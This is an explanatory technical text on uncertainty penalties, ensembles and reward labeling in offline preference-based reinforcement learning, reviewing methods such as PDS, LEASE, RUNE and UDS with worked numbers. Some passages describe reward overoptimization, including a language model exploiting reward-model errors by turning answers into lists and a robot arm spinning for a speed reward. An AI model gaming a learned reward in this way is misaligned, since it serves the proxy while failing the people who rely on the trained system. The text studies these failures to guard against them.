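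On the judged clips, the training loss pulls all the networks towards similar predictions. On a half-stumble that nobody judged, each network's score depends largely on its starting weights and the order of its batches. The spread of the scores therefore estimates how much the judgments leave undetermined, not how noisy they are. If judges split evenly between two clips, every network will predict a tie after training on enough of their judgments, so the networks will no longer disagree.

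The networks' scores need a common scale before they can be compared, because training on preference comparisons doesn't fix a reward's offset. One network may score a stride 0.5 and a stumble 0.1 while another scores them 0.8 and 0.4. The scores differ by 0.3 on each step, but this difference is meaningless because both networks prefer the stride by the same margin. Liang and colleagues pass every output through a tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1. This limits the problem but doesn't remove it, and it can hide disagreement near the ends of the range. Raw scores of 3 and 6 become 0.995 and 0.99999, so a step that the networks rate very differently can look certain.

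It is safer to subtract each network's mean score over the judged steps and divide by its standard deviation over those steps. Computing these statistics over the whole buffer would let arbitrary scores on unsupported states affect the scale everywhere.

Even with scores on a common scale, a few networks give only a rough estimate of the spread. If their errors are normally distributed, the standard deviation calculated from three networks is typically off by about half, and the one calculated from ten is off by about a quarter. In a buffer of a million steps, some unsupported steps will by chance get high, nearly equal scores from all the networks.

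### Averaging, the minimum and a penalty

Suppose five reward models score two stored steps, an ordinary stride and the half-stumble. Their predictions for the stride are 0.60, 0.58, 0.62, 0.61 and 0.59, with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.014. For the half-stumble they are 1.4, 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.49. An uncertainty penalty subtracts $\lambda$ standard deviations from the mean:

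$$\tilde r(s,a) = \mu(s,a) - \lambda\,\sigma(s,a)$$

| Rule | Stride | Half-stumble |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Mean minus the largest gap between two models | 0.56 | −0.60 |

The mean ranks the half-stumble first and the other rules rank it last. With the penalty, the order reverses at any $\lambda$ above 0.21.

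Averaging reduces only the random part of the error. That was enough in the "stay inside" grid, where averaging five models prevented the failures that occurred with a single model. But in an average, a well-supported 0.70 counts the same as a guess of 0.70.

Taking the minimum imposes a penalty that grows with the size of the ensemble. With normally distributed errors, the minimum is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean for three models, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. Adding models therefore makes the rule more cautious even if the evidence has not changed. An explicit $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty separately from the size of the ensemble.

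### Why a low estimate is safer than an accurate-looking one

A penalty helps because it removes the need for accurate rewards on bad behaviour. Let $u(s,a)$ be a penalty that is at least as large as the reward error at every pair, so that $|\hat r - r| \le u$. The penalized reward $\hat r - u$ is then never above the true reward. Write $\underline{J}$ for the return under the penalized reward, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximizes it. With $\pi^*$ as the truly best policy,

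$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) - \underline{J}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) - \underline{J}(\pi^*) \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}[u]$$

The first step holds because the true return of $\hat\pi$ is at least its penalized return. The second holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalized return of all policies. The last applies the return identity to $\pi^*$, where the penalized reward is at most $2u$ below the true reward.

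With the penalty, the bound on the loss depends only on the penalty along the best policy's path. If that penalty averages 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss is at most 2 points out of 100, however wrong the reward model is elsewhere. Without a penalty, the bound also depends on the reward model's error along the chosen policy's path. If that error is 0.5 per step, the bound rises to 51.

The argument requires $u$ to cover the error at every pair. A standard deviation from five networks comes with no such guarantee.

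### Provable Data Sharing

Provable Data Sharing (PDS) instead derives the penalty from a formula. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, for settings with a small dataset that has rewards and a larger one that doesn't. (This is a different group from the Hu and colleagues who studied query-policy misalignment.) PDS learns a reward model from the small dataset and uses that model to label the larger one. The small dataset contains numerical rewards rather than comparisons, which makes the problem easier than learning from human choices.

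Many offline algorithms already use pessimistic value estimates. The theory of PDS builds on pessimistic value iteration, which subtracts more from a value estimate where the dataset has fewer similar transitions. A million unlabelled transitions reduce this subtraction because they show what happens after each action, but they provide no evidence about rewards. If predicted rewards are used without a penalty, the algorithm therefore subtracts less where it relies on those predictions, and its value estimates may no longer be lower bounds.

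PDS restores the lower bound by penalizing the reward as well. The theory assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features $\phi(s,a)$ and lies between 0 and $r_{\max}$. Ridge regression, a form of least squares that keeps weights small, estimates the weights $\hat\theta$ from $N_0$ labelled steps. The label is

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \max\Big\{\phi(s,a)^\top\hat\theta - \alpha\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\; 0\Big\}, \qquad \Lambda = \nu I + \sum_{i=1}^{N_0}\phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

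where $\nu$ sets the strength of the regression's preference for small weights and $\alpha$ sets the width of the confidence interval. The matrix $\Lambda$ records how many labelled steps point in each direction of feature space. If each feature simply marks one of $d$ kinds of step and $\nu = 1$, the square root is $1/\sqrt{1+n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels for that kind. The penalty is $\alpha$ without any labels, half of $\alpha$ after 3 and a tenth after 99. Unlabelled steps never enter $\Lambda$, so adding more of them leaves the penalty as it was.

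When labels are scarce, or the labelled and unlabelled steps differ greatly, the penalty exceeds the predicted reward and the reward label falls to zero. PDS then becomes the same as UDS, an earlier method that gives every unlabelled step a reward of zero.

The constants in the theory make this happen quickly. With 10 kinds of step, 100 labels for each, a maximum reward of 1 and 95 percent confidence, the confidence interval that the paper adopts from earlier work gives $\alpha = 8.2$ and a penalty of 0.82. A step with a predicted reward of 0.9 is then labeled 0.08. The looser $\alpha$ in the main theorem gives a penalty of 2.3, which is more than the maximum reward, so every label is zero.

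That theorem bounds how far the final policy falls short of the best one:

$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \frac{2\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{c\,d^{3/2}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\zeta_1}{m_0+m_1}} + 2d\sqrt{\frac{\zeta_2}{m_0}}\,\right]$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ are logarithmic factors. $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the effective sizes of the labelled and unlabelled datasets. Each is the dataset's number of steps multiplied by a coverage coefficient, which describes how well the dataset covers the best policy. A higher coefficient means better coverage, unlike the coverage ratio used earlier. If the best policy visits some kind of step 50 times as often as the dataset does, the coefficient is at most 0.02.

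The first term comes from not knowing where actions lead, and both labelled and unlabelled steps reduce it. The second comes from not knowing the rewards, which only labelled steps can reduce. Adding 450,000 unlabelled steps to 50,000 labelled ones of equal coverage lowers the first term by 68 percent but leaves the second unchanged. Halving the second would take about 200,000 labelled steps. Adding more experience to a replay buffer therefore can't replace judgments.

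The theorem covers a slower procedure, which searches among the reward functions that fit the labelled data for the single one that gives the lowest optimal value. The label above instead takes the lower end of the interval separately at each step, which is easier to compute and more cautious.

### What the penalty gained

For neural networks, PDS replaces the formula with an ensemble of ten reward models and the label

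$$\tilde r(s,a) = \max\Big\{\min_j f_{\theta_j}(s,a) - k\,\sigma(s,a),\; 0\Big\}, \qquad k = 25\,\frac{\max(\bar\mu_0 - \bar\mu_1, 0)}{|\bar\mu_0| + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar\mu_0$ and $\bar\mu_1$ are the mean predicted rewards on the labelled and unlabelled data and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the means are 0.8 and 0.6, $k$ is about 6.25. The stride from the earlier example then gets 0.49 and the half-stumble gets 0. If the unlabelled data look at least as good as the labelled data, $k$ is zero and the label is the minimum. The labelled and newly scored steps then go to implicit Q-learning (IQL), which trains its critic only on actions found in the dataset.

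The researchers tested the method on a hopping robot and a two-legged walker, with 50,000 labelled steps. "Random", "medium" and "expert" describe the policy that collected the data. Scores are means over five runs, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

| Task | Labelled / unlabelled data | Zero labels | Plain prediction | PDS | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Medium / medium, 100,000 | 58.7 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 66.3 |
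| Hopper | Medium / medium, 400,000 | 57.3 | 68.9 | 77.8 | 67.4 |
| Hopper | Medium / medium, 600,000 | 56.6 | 68.5 | 75.9 | 68.2 |
| Hopper | Expert / random, 100,000 | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| Hopper | Random / expert, 100,000 | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker | Medium / medium, 100,000 | 70.8 | 71.4 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| Walker | Medium / medium, 400,000 | 75.3 | 70.9 | 80.1 | 77.7 |
| Walker | Medium / medium, 600,000 | 74.8 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 79.1 |
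| Walker | Expert / random, 100,000 | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| Walker | Random / expert, 100,000 | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

The rows with expert labels and random unlabelled data are the closest match to a replay buffer whose judgments are mostly about late, competent behaviour. In those rows, predicting rewards without the penalty does badly on both robots. Adding the penalty helps a great deal, but assigning zero reward to the unlabelled data still does better on the hopper.

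In the last column, where the unlabelled data come from an expert, PDS and even plain prediction far outperform the true rewards. More accurate labels can't explain this, so something else in training must also affect the scores, which makes them an imperfect measure of label quality.

An appendix compares PDS with a plain average of ten reward models to separate the effect of the penalty from that of averaging. With expert labels and random unlabelled data, PDS scored 77.6 on the walker and the average scored 18.9. On the hopper, PDS scored 61.5 and the average 39.4. With random labels and expert unlabelled data, PDS led by about 14 points on the walker and 15 on the hopper.

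PDS scores 77.6 in the appendix but 39.5 in the main results for what appears to be the same setup, so the size of its gain is uncertain. Stopping the reward model's training after two passes through the data raised plain prediction's score on the walker to 39.6 without any penalty. If the lower PDS score is right, PDS only matches that result.

Navigation tasks provide better evidence that the penalty matters when the labelled and unlabelled data differ. A four-legged robot learned to reach one goal in a maze, with rewards available only for data assigned to that goal. In one version, each trajectory was assigned to the goal nearest its end point, which made the labelled data unlike the rest. On the two datasets split this way, PDS scored 40.0 and 53.2, compared with 26.2 and 20.2 for plain prediction. When the trajectories were split at random, its leads shrank to 2.0 and 0.3 points. On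 four robot-arm tasks, PDS averaged 119.1 and plain prediction 105.5, but almost all of the difference came from the drawer-opening task.

The automatic rule for $k$ can lower the penalty during rescoring when it should raise it. The rule compares predicted means, so a reward model that overrates unfamiliar steps raises $\bar\mu_1$ and lowers the penalty. The minimum still offers some protection.

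Rewards learned from comparisons also have an arbitrary zero point. If they are normalised to a mean of zero, a floor at zero removes the differences among roughly half of the steps, and the denominator of $k$ is close to zero. A floor near the lowest reward on the judged steps and a fixed $\lambda$ would be more sensible.

Removing the floor can also cause problems if an episode can end early. If penalized rewards in an uncertain region are −0.1 per step, the agent gets a higher return by falling over immediately than by staying there for 100 more steps. The constant bonus had the opposite effect, rewarding the agent for staying upright.

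### The kernel version

Few real tasks have rewards and dynamics that are linear in known features. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lai, Chang and Wu, 2024) extends PDS with kernel ridge regression. A kernel measures how similar two state-action pairs are, and the predicted reward is a weighted sum of similarities to the labelled steps. The linear model is the special case with a linear kernel.

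If the kernel fades with distance, a step unlike every labelled one has a prediction near zero and the greatest possible uncertainty. PDS's floor would then make its penalized label zero. The kernel therefore measures how well the labelled data support a state.

The bound again has two parts. For episodes of $H$ steps and a kernel with $d$ effective dimensions, it is of the order

$$H\sqrt{\frac{d}{N_1}} + H^{5/2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N_2}}$$

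where $N_1$ and $N_2$ now count labelled and unlabelled trajectories. In the linear case, the second part is better than that of PDS by a factor of $\sqrt d$ and worse by a factor of $\sqrt H$, because the method splits the data into $H$ folds. For a walking task with 1,000 steps per episode, the trade pays only if $d$ is above 1,000. These rates also assume that the data cover every policy under consideration. That is a heavy requirement, since the attraction of pessimism was that covering the best policy is enough.

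### Penalties in a simulator and filters on labels

Pace and colleagues add a second source of uncertainty. Their method, Sim-OPRL, learns a simulator from the offline dataset and trains the policy inside it, so it has to guard against wrong transitions as well as wrong rewards. The policy maximizes its simulated return under a reward with two penalties:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \mu(s,a) - \lambda_1\,g_{\text{reward}}(s,a) - \lambda_2\,g_{\text{sim}}(s,a)$$

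As before, $\mu$ is the mean of the reward ensemble. The first penalty uses $g_{\text{reward}}$, the largest gap between any two reward models, as in the last row of the earlier table. The second uses $g_{\text{sim}}$, the corresponding gap for an ensemble of simulators. A replay buffer holds real transitions, so rescoring it requires only the first penalty.

The theory uses the reward gap over a whole trajectory, but the practical version adds up the sizes of the gaps at each step, which is more cautious. Suppose one reward model scores 50 steps of a trajectory 0.1 higher than another model does, and the other 50 steps 0.1 lower. Their totals are equal, so the gap over the whole trajectory is zero, but the step gaps add up to 10.

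To choose questions, Sim-OPRL simulates policies that could still be the best and asks about the pairs of trajectories on which its reward models disagree most. When choosing the final policy, it penalizes disagreement instead, subtracting it from the predicted reward. Pace and colleagues counted the comparisons needed to get within 20 points of the best return on a 100-point scale. OPRL with disagreement-based questions needed 71 on a cheetah-running task and 642 in a simulation of sepsis treatment, while Sim-OPRL needed 50 and 225. The gain can't be attributed to the reward penalty, because the two methods also ask different questions and the ablations mostly test pessimism about the simulator.

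*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the ensemble to filter training data. It trains three reward models on 100 comparisons, with labels from people for the locomotion tasks and from the true reward for the hand-manipulation tasks. The reward models then label pairs of trajectories from a learned simulator. A pair enters the training set only if the average predicted probability for the winner is above a threshold (0.85 or 0.95) and the standard deviation of the three probabilities is below another (0.05 or 0.08).

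Predictions of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.98 pass, while 0.99, 0.99 and 0.70 fail the second condition despite a mean of 0.89. After training, the reward model scores the offline dataset without a penalty, so the filter can improve the predictions but doesn't lower the uncertain ones.

The paper bounds the reward model's expected loss $\mathcal{L}$ by its training loss $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$ and three further terms:

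$$\mathcal{L} \;\le\; \hat{\mathcal{L}} + \eta\,\Omega + 4\hat{\mathfrak{R}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2(N_l+N_u)}}$$

Here, $\eta$ is the share of wrong pseudo-labels, $\Omega$ is the largest possible loss on one pair, and $\hat{\mathfrak{R}}$ measures how flexible the network is. $N_l$ and $N_u$ are the numbers of original and generated comparisons. The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. At 95 percent confidence, increasing the number of comparisons from 100 to 10,000 reduces the last term from 0.41 to 0.04. If 12.6 percent of the new labels are wrong and $\Omega$ is 3, the second term adds 0.38, which cancels the gain. The bound also assumes that all pairs come from one distribution, which is false if a filter keeps only the easy ones.

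In the experiments, filtering raised the average accuracy of the pseudo-labels from 85.4 to 87.4 percent on three hand-manipulation tasks. The paper's text gives gains of up to 6.9 percent on single tasks, but its own table doesn't support that figure. The table below gives normalised scores averaged over six datasets and three runs. CQL (conservative Q-learning) is an offline method that lowers the values of actions outside the data.

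| Tasks and learner | 100 comparisons | 100 plus filtered pseudo-labels | 2,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, CQL | 59.4 | 64.4 | 64.5 |
| Locomotion, IQL | 65.2 | 66.4 | 77.9 |
| Hand, CQL | 59.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| Hand, IQL | 67.1 | 71.3 | 70.1 |

In the first row, 3.5 of the 5 points come from one walker dataset where results varied widely between runs, so the apparent twentyfold saving in judgments may not be reliable. In the second row, filtered pseudo-labels close only a tenth of the gap to 2,000 comparisons. On one cheetah dataset with IQL, unfiltered pseudo-labels lowered the score from 59.1 to 54.5, while filtered ones raised it to 60.2. Liu and colleagues also found that 20 comparisons did almost as well as 100, which they attribute to the simple rewards in these tasks.

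### Rewarding the same disagreement

The method of Liang and colleagues, RUNE, adds the disagreement instead of subtracting it:

$$r_t = \mu(s_t,a_t) + \beta_t\,\sigma(s_t,a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t$$

With the starting weight $\beta_0 = 0.05$, the stride from the earlier example gets 0.60 and the half-stumble gets 0.72. This gives the agent a slight incentive to stumble again, and a judge may then see the stumble. The weight decays at a rate $\rho$ that the researchers tuned between 0.001 and 0.00001 per step, so it halves after about 700 to 70,000 steps. After each update of the reward models, RUNE rescores the whole buffer with the new mean and standard deviation.

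Adding this bonus to PEBBLE raised the success rate from 80 to 100 percent for closing a door with 500 comparisons, and from 94 to 99 percent for opening a drawer with 5,000. On harder tasks, the runs varied too much to tell whether it helped. For unlocking a door with 2,500 comparisons, success went from 64 to 80 percent, but with standard deviations of 45 and 40 points over five runs. On the door-opening task, the learned reward was also closer to the true one with the bonus, by EPIC distance measured on transitions from a random policy.

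The bonus is useful while a judge is still answering questions, because visiting an uncertain state can produce a clip that the judge can use to correct the state's score. The penalty is more suitable for an offline dataset, or after the last comparison, when the score will no longer be corrected and the bonus would only attract the policy to possible errors. An online run could therefore explore with a decaying bonus and apply a penalty in its final rescoring. Liang and colleagues use the decaying bonus but not the penalty.

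### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can't reveal a mistake that all its members make. Write the score from reward model $i$ as

$$\hat r_i = r + b + e_i$$

where $b$ is an error common to all of them and $e_i$ is its own. The spread depends only on the $e_i$. If $b$ is 0.5 and the $e_i$ have a standard deviation of 0.05, it takes $\lambda = 10$ to cancel the shared error. More members bring the average closer to $r + b$, which is still wrong.

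In the 2023 paper *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues studied language models, using a larger reward model in place of the human judge to detect when a higher learned reward no longer meant a better answer. They scored each answer by either the lowest reward in the ensemble or the mean reward minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-N selection, these rules almost eliminated the decline in answer quality and improved performance by up to 70 percent. In PPO, they reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the original language model prevented it without lowering performance.

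Using the variance makes the strength of the penalty depend on the reward's scale. If all scores double, the standard deviation doubles but the variance quadruples. Anyone who copies a value of $\lambda$ from one reward model to another has to compare the scales of the two models' rewards.

*Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, compared two kinds of ensemble. In the first, the reward models shared a pretrained network and differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. In the second, they also came from separate pretraining runs. Both kinds beat single reward models, and the second generalised better, presumably because its members shared less. But neither fully stopped the trained model from exploiting the reward models' errors. In one case it turned more and more of its answers into lists, a format that all the reward models overrated.

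The models in both studies were small by the standards of 2026, so the size of the gains may not carry over. The argument about shared errors doesn't depend on model size. Ackermann and colleagues found in 2025 that a network of limited capacity errs where training data are rare. This suggests one source of shared errors, since networks of the same design trained on the same responses will tend to err in the same places. An ensemble would miss such an error, but the reweighting that Ackermann and colleagues propose can reduce it.

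Robots have the same problem. Any network trained on the reaching arm's data could have learned the same small reward for speed that made the arm spin. All the networks in an ensemble may also confidently agree on a way of reaching a goal that used to work but no longer does.

### Choosing λ and what it costs

Whether disagreement predicts error needs to be tested. Pace and colleagues prove that their penalized return is a lower bound only if the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, meaning that the true reward lies within the stated range as often as it should. They also note that the exact widths of the ranges in the theory can't be estimated, so their practical method has adjustable weights. The hand tasks in *LEASE* use a confidence threshold of 0.95, but the pseudo-labels were only about 87 percent accurate. If that figure describes the pairs that passed the filter, the reward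 models were overconfident.

The mixed pairs from the buffer test can be used to choose $\lambda$ because they compare an unsupported clip with a supported one. One can subtract the penalty from every step, add up the scores again, and count the errors in each direction. The first row below repeats the invented result for old, unsupported clips, and the other rows continue the example.

| λ | Overrated, per 100 pairs | Underrated, per 100 pairs |
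|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 9 |
| 1 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 5 | 22 |

Total errors are almost equal at $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$. The safer choice for a final policy is 2, because an overrated clip can draw the policy towards it, which is worse than missing the chance to learn from an underrated one. If the number of overrated clips hardly falls as $\lambda$ grows, the models share the error, and new judgments will help more than a larger penalty. The test needs repeating after the reward models change, since the scores and their spread will also change.

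The penalty can steer the policy away from behaviour that is good but unfamiliar. Suppose a new gait has a true reward of 0.9 per step, and the ensemble predicts 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.4. With $\lambda = 1$, the gait's penalized reward is 0.5, so the policy favours the familiar stride at 0.6. If the stride's true reward is also 0.6, the policy loses 0.3 per step, or 30 points of return at $\gamma = 0.99$. In online training this loss can persist because the agent avoids the gait, so no judge sees it and the ensemble's disagreement never falls.

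Filters have a similar drawback. On a medium-quality walker dataset with CQL, raising *LEASE*'s confidence threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 lowered the score from 78.4 to 70.6, while on a pen-turning task it raised the score from 127.0 to 130.6. *LEASE* attributes the difference to the simpler rewards in hand manipulation, which make the reward model accurate enough there for a strict threshold. It also warns that a stricter filter generally gives cleaner labels but may leave a narrower range of behaviour to learn from.

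Penalizing uncertain rewards doesn't always have this drawback. With random labelled data and expert unlabelled data, nearly all the good behaviour was unfamiliar, yet PDS still scored 92.3 and 101.4. Its rule reduces the penalty weight $k$ to zero when the unlabelled data look better than the labelled data. The reward models were right about the unlabelled data in this case, but the rule would have relaxed the penalty just as far if they had been wrong.

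## When to use a different label, and when wrong labels do little harm

A penalty lowers an uncertain prediction, but the label still depends on that prediction. For stored steps that have no support in the preference buffer, one can also ignore the prediction. For example, the half-stumble has a predicted reward of 0.7. If it instead gets the lowest reward found on any judged step, the critic still learns where the stumble leads, but not that it earns a high reward. Sampling the step less often limits its influence, whatever its label. Excluding it removes the false reward, but also the record of what the action does. One can also train only on the judged steps, with labels taken directly from the judge's answers.

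In offline learning, these options sometimes work better than a learned reward, even though they discard predictions that may be roughly right. One reason is that offline algorithms can produce good policies from rewards that are plainly wrong.

### Zero reward for unlabelled steps

Yu, Kumar and colleagues studied the first option in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their method, UDS (unlabeled data sharing), takes a small dataset with true rewards, adds a large one without rewards, and labels every added step with a reward of zero. Zero is the lowest reward in the task, after shifting the reward scale if necessary. Shifting the scale is harmless only if episodes have a fixed length.

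Their guarantee compares the learned policy $\hat\pi$ with $\pi_\beta$, the mixture of policies that produced the combined data:

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi_\beta) - \text{reward bias} - \text{sampling error} + \text{policy improvement}$$

The reward bias is the cost of the wrong labels:

$$\text{reward bias} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(d^{\beta}(s,a)-d^{\hat\pi}(s,a)\big)\,\big(1-f(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a)$$

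Here $d^\beta$ and $d^{\hat\pi}$ are the occupancies of the two policies, and $f$ is the fraction of a pair's occurrences that have a true reward. If a random tenth of the data has true rewards and the rest is labeled zero, the average label of every pair is a tenth of its true reward. This doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the zeros do no harm.

Wrong labels cause problems when $f$ varies. Suppose a slow stride worth 0.3 always has its true label, while a fast stride worth 1 occurs only in the unlabelled data and so is labelled 0. The policy then learns the slow stride. If fast strides make up half the data and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bias is 50 points out of 100.

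The sampling error comes from estimating the results of actions from a limited number of examples. It shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of stored steps. It grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$, while the bias grows only in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so extra data help more in long tasks. The last term is how much offline training improves on the behaviour in the data.

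Yu and colleagues also explain why zeros might work better than a learned reward. A zero label can only underrate a step, while a reward predictor can also overrate one, and training steers the policy towards the steps it overrates.

To reduce the bias further, the method also selects which unlabelled steps to use. If reducing bias were the only goal, the ideal dataset would contain each pair in proportion to $\sqrt{d_L\, d^{\hat\pi}}$, where $d_L$ is the pair's frequency in the labelled data and $d^{\hat\pi}$ is its frequency in the policy's behaviour. A pair that makes up 4 percent of the labelled data and 9 percent of the policy's behaviour gets a weight of 6 percent before normalisation, and a pair missing from either gets none. Because these frequencies are hard to estimate, the method instead keeps an unlabelled step only if its conservative value estimate exceeds a set percentile of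 the estimates for the labelled steps.

### Zeros against learned rewards

The table compares the options on each task. "Expert / random" means expert data with rewards and random data without rewards. For the doors, drawers, walker and multi-goal mazes, the unlabelled data come from the other tasks in the same group. The walker figures are returns, and the rest are normalised scores or success rates in percent.

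| Task | Exclude | Zero | Zero, selected steps | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert / random | 77.1 | 78.6 | 81.5 | 67.6 | 86.1 |
| Hopper, expert / medium | 77.1 | 64.4 | 78.3 | 51.7 | 64.6 |
| Ant, medium maze | 17.2 | 82.7 | 82.6 | 0.0 | 83.1 |
| Ant, large maze | 0.7 | 33.1 | 47.1 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| Ant, medium maze, 3 goals | 21.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 | 3.8 | 22.9 |
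| Ant, large maze, 7 goals | 13.3 | 14.2 | 18.4 | 5.9 | 16.7 |
| Door open | 14.5 | 51.9 | 61.3 | 0.0 | 34.3 |
| Door close | 4.0 | 12.3 | 54.0 | 99.3 | 48.3 |
| Drawer open | 16.0 | 61.8 | 73.5 | 13.3 | 55.1 |
| Drawer close | 99.0 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 50.3 | 98.8 |
| Walker, forward | 590 | 665 | 880 | 521 | 701 |
| Walker, backward | 615 | 689 | 718 | 417 | 757 |
| Walker, jump | 1,575 | 1,036 | 1,488 | 583 | 885 |

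Labelling the data with zero rewards worked better than using predicted rewards in every row except door closing. Excluding the unlabelled data worked better than zero rewards in two rows, the hopper with medium data and the jumping walker. True rewards did no better than exclusion in those two rows, so the loss came mainly from the added data rather than from its labels. Selecting steps recovered most or all of the loss.

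Yu and colleagues point out that about 60 percent of the data shared between the door and drawer tasks had succeeded, so most of the zeros were wrong. The success rate was 99 percent for door closing and 92 percent for drawer closing, because the door and drawer start out closed in the other tasks. For drawer opening it was 0.1 percent, so nearly all the zeros there were correct. Drawer closing hardly needed the extra data, and zeros did badly on door closing. Door opening, with a success rate of about 47 percent, is the only task where many zeros were wrong and the gain was large.

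The amount of labelled data matters too. With a million unlabelled medium steps on the hopper, doubling the expert labels from 10,000 to 20,000 raised the predictor's score from 51.7 to 96.7, while using zeros as the labels scored 99.2. The predictor also had no uncertainty penalty. Provable Data Sharing, which had 50,000 labels and used such a penalty, beat zeros in nine of the ten comparisons described earlier.

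Labelling the extra data with zero reward does the most harm when the labelled data already cover the task reasonably well and the extra data are poor. On the hopper task with medium labelled data and random unlabelled data, using zeros gave a score of 9.9, while leaving out the unlabelled data gave 28.7. In another test of door opening, with 152,000 labelled steps, zeros cut the success rate from 14.8 percent to 0 percent.

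The most puzzling result comes from random labelled data and expert unlabelled data, where the zeros mark the best behaviour as the worst. With 10,000 labelled steps, the hopper's score depended on how much expert data the researchers added:

| Unlabelled expert steps | Zero | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 71.9 |
| 100,000 | 81.8 | 96.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 97.0 | 102.8 |

The agents copied the expert's behaviour once it dominated the dataset, because offline algorithms maximise the labels but also keep the policy close to behaviour that is common in the data. An algorithm that only maximised the labels would avoid the expert's behaviour.

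### Good policies from zero and negated rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) examined this effect in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by training about 16,000 offline agents. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They tested five algorithms: ATAC and PSPI, which are provably pessimistic; IQL and CQL, which are more widely used; and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a desired return. Most of the data came from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets.

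| Data | Result with wrong rewards |
|---|---|
| Hopper (random, medium), walker (medium) | ATAC and PSPI generally did well, in a few cases better than with true rewards; IQL and CQL did so only sometimes |
| Expert data | Expert-level policies on the cheetah and walker; IQL and CQL scored lower on the hopper |
| Hopper and walker, medium-replay | Generally worse than with true rewards |
| Cheetah, other data | Mostly no better than imitating the data |
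| 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World | ATAC and PSPI mostly matched or beat imitation |

The paper's results for CQL on the walker are unclear because one passage reports almost complete failure on every walker dataset, while another reports expert-level performance on the expert data.

Li and colleagues attribute the good results to two conditions that must hold together. The first is pessimism, which makes the agent avoid leaving the data in the long run as well as at the next step. The paper calls this a survival instinct. In effect, the algorithm maximises the given reward among policies whose trajectories stay within the data. The second is a favourable bias in the data, meaning that the policies that can stay within it are mostly good.

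Recordings of a hopping robot have this bias because they stop when the robot falls. Suppose every reward is zero and the algorithm assigns a value of −100 to anything beyond the data. With $\gamma = 0.99$, behaviour that leads to a fall after 50 steps has a value of $0.99^{50} \times (-100)$, or about −61, while behaviour that lasts 500 steps has a value of about −0.7. The agent therefore learns to stay up, and the robot also travels further in the longer recordings.

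Negated rewards require more pessimism. If every step has a reward of −1, both behaviours are worth −100, because a fall is no worse than continuing. With a value of −200 beyond the data, the short behaviour is worth −161 and the long one −101, so staying up is again the better behaviour.

Before training with wrong rewards, the researchers removed the final transitions, which mark a fall as the end of the episode, from the hopper and walker data. A replay buffer normally contains these transitions, so the effect may not carry over to one. If they stay in and the algorithm treats the value after a fall as zero, negated rewards can make falling attractive, because it ends the negative rewards.

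In the robot-arm data, the bias comes instead from how trajectories end. A successful trajectory ends with a signal that the goal state can continue indefinitely, while a failed one stops after 500 steps. Staying within the data therefore favours success, even though failed trajectories collect more reward under random or negated labels.

### Which benchmarks depend on the reward

If zeros produce a good policy on some dataset, a good policy trained on a learned reward says little about the reward model. Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, had already tested offline datasets for this problem, and Shin and colleagues later gave fuller results. They trained a policy with the true rewards, one with all rewards set to the dataset's average, and one with all rewards set to zero, and added a random baseline. The degradation percentage is then

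$$\frac{\max\big(\text{true} - \text{best alternative},\; 0\big)}{\text{true} - \text{worst alternative}} \times 100$$

where each term is the score of the corresponding policy. They kept a dataset for testing reward models if this reached 20 percent.

| Dataset | True | Average | Zero | Random | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
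| Merging traffic, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| Cheetah, random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| Cheetah, medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
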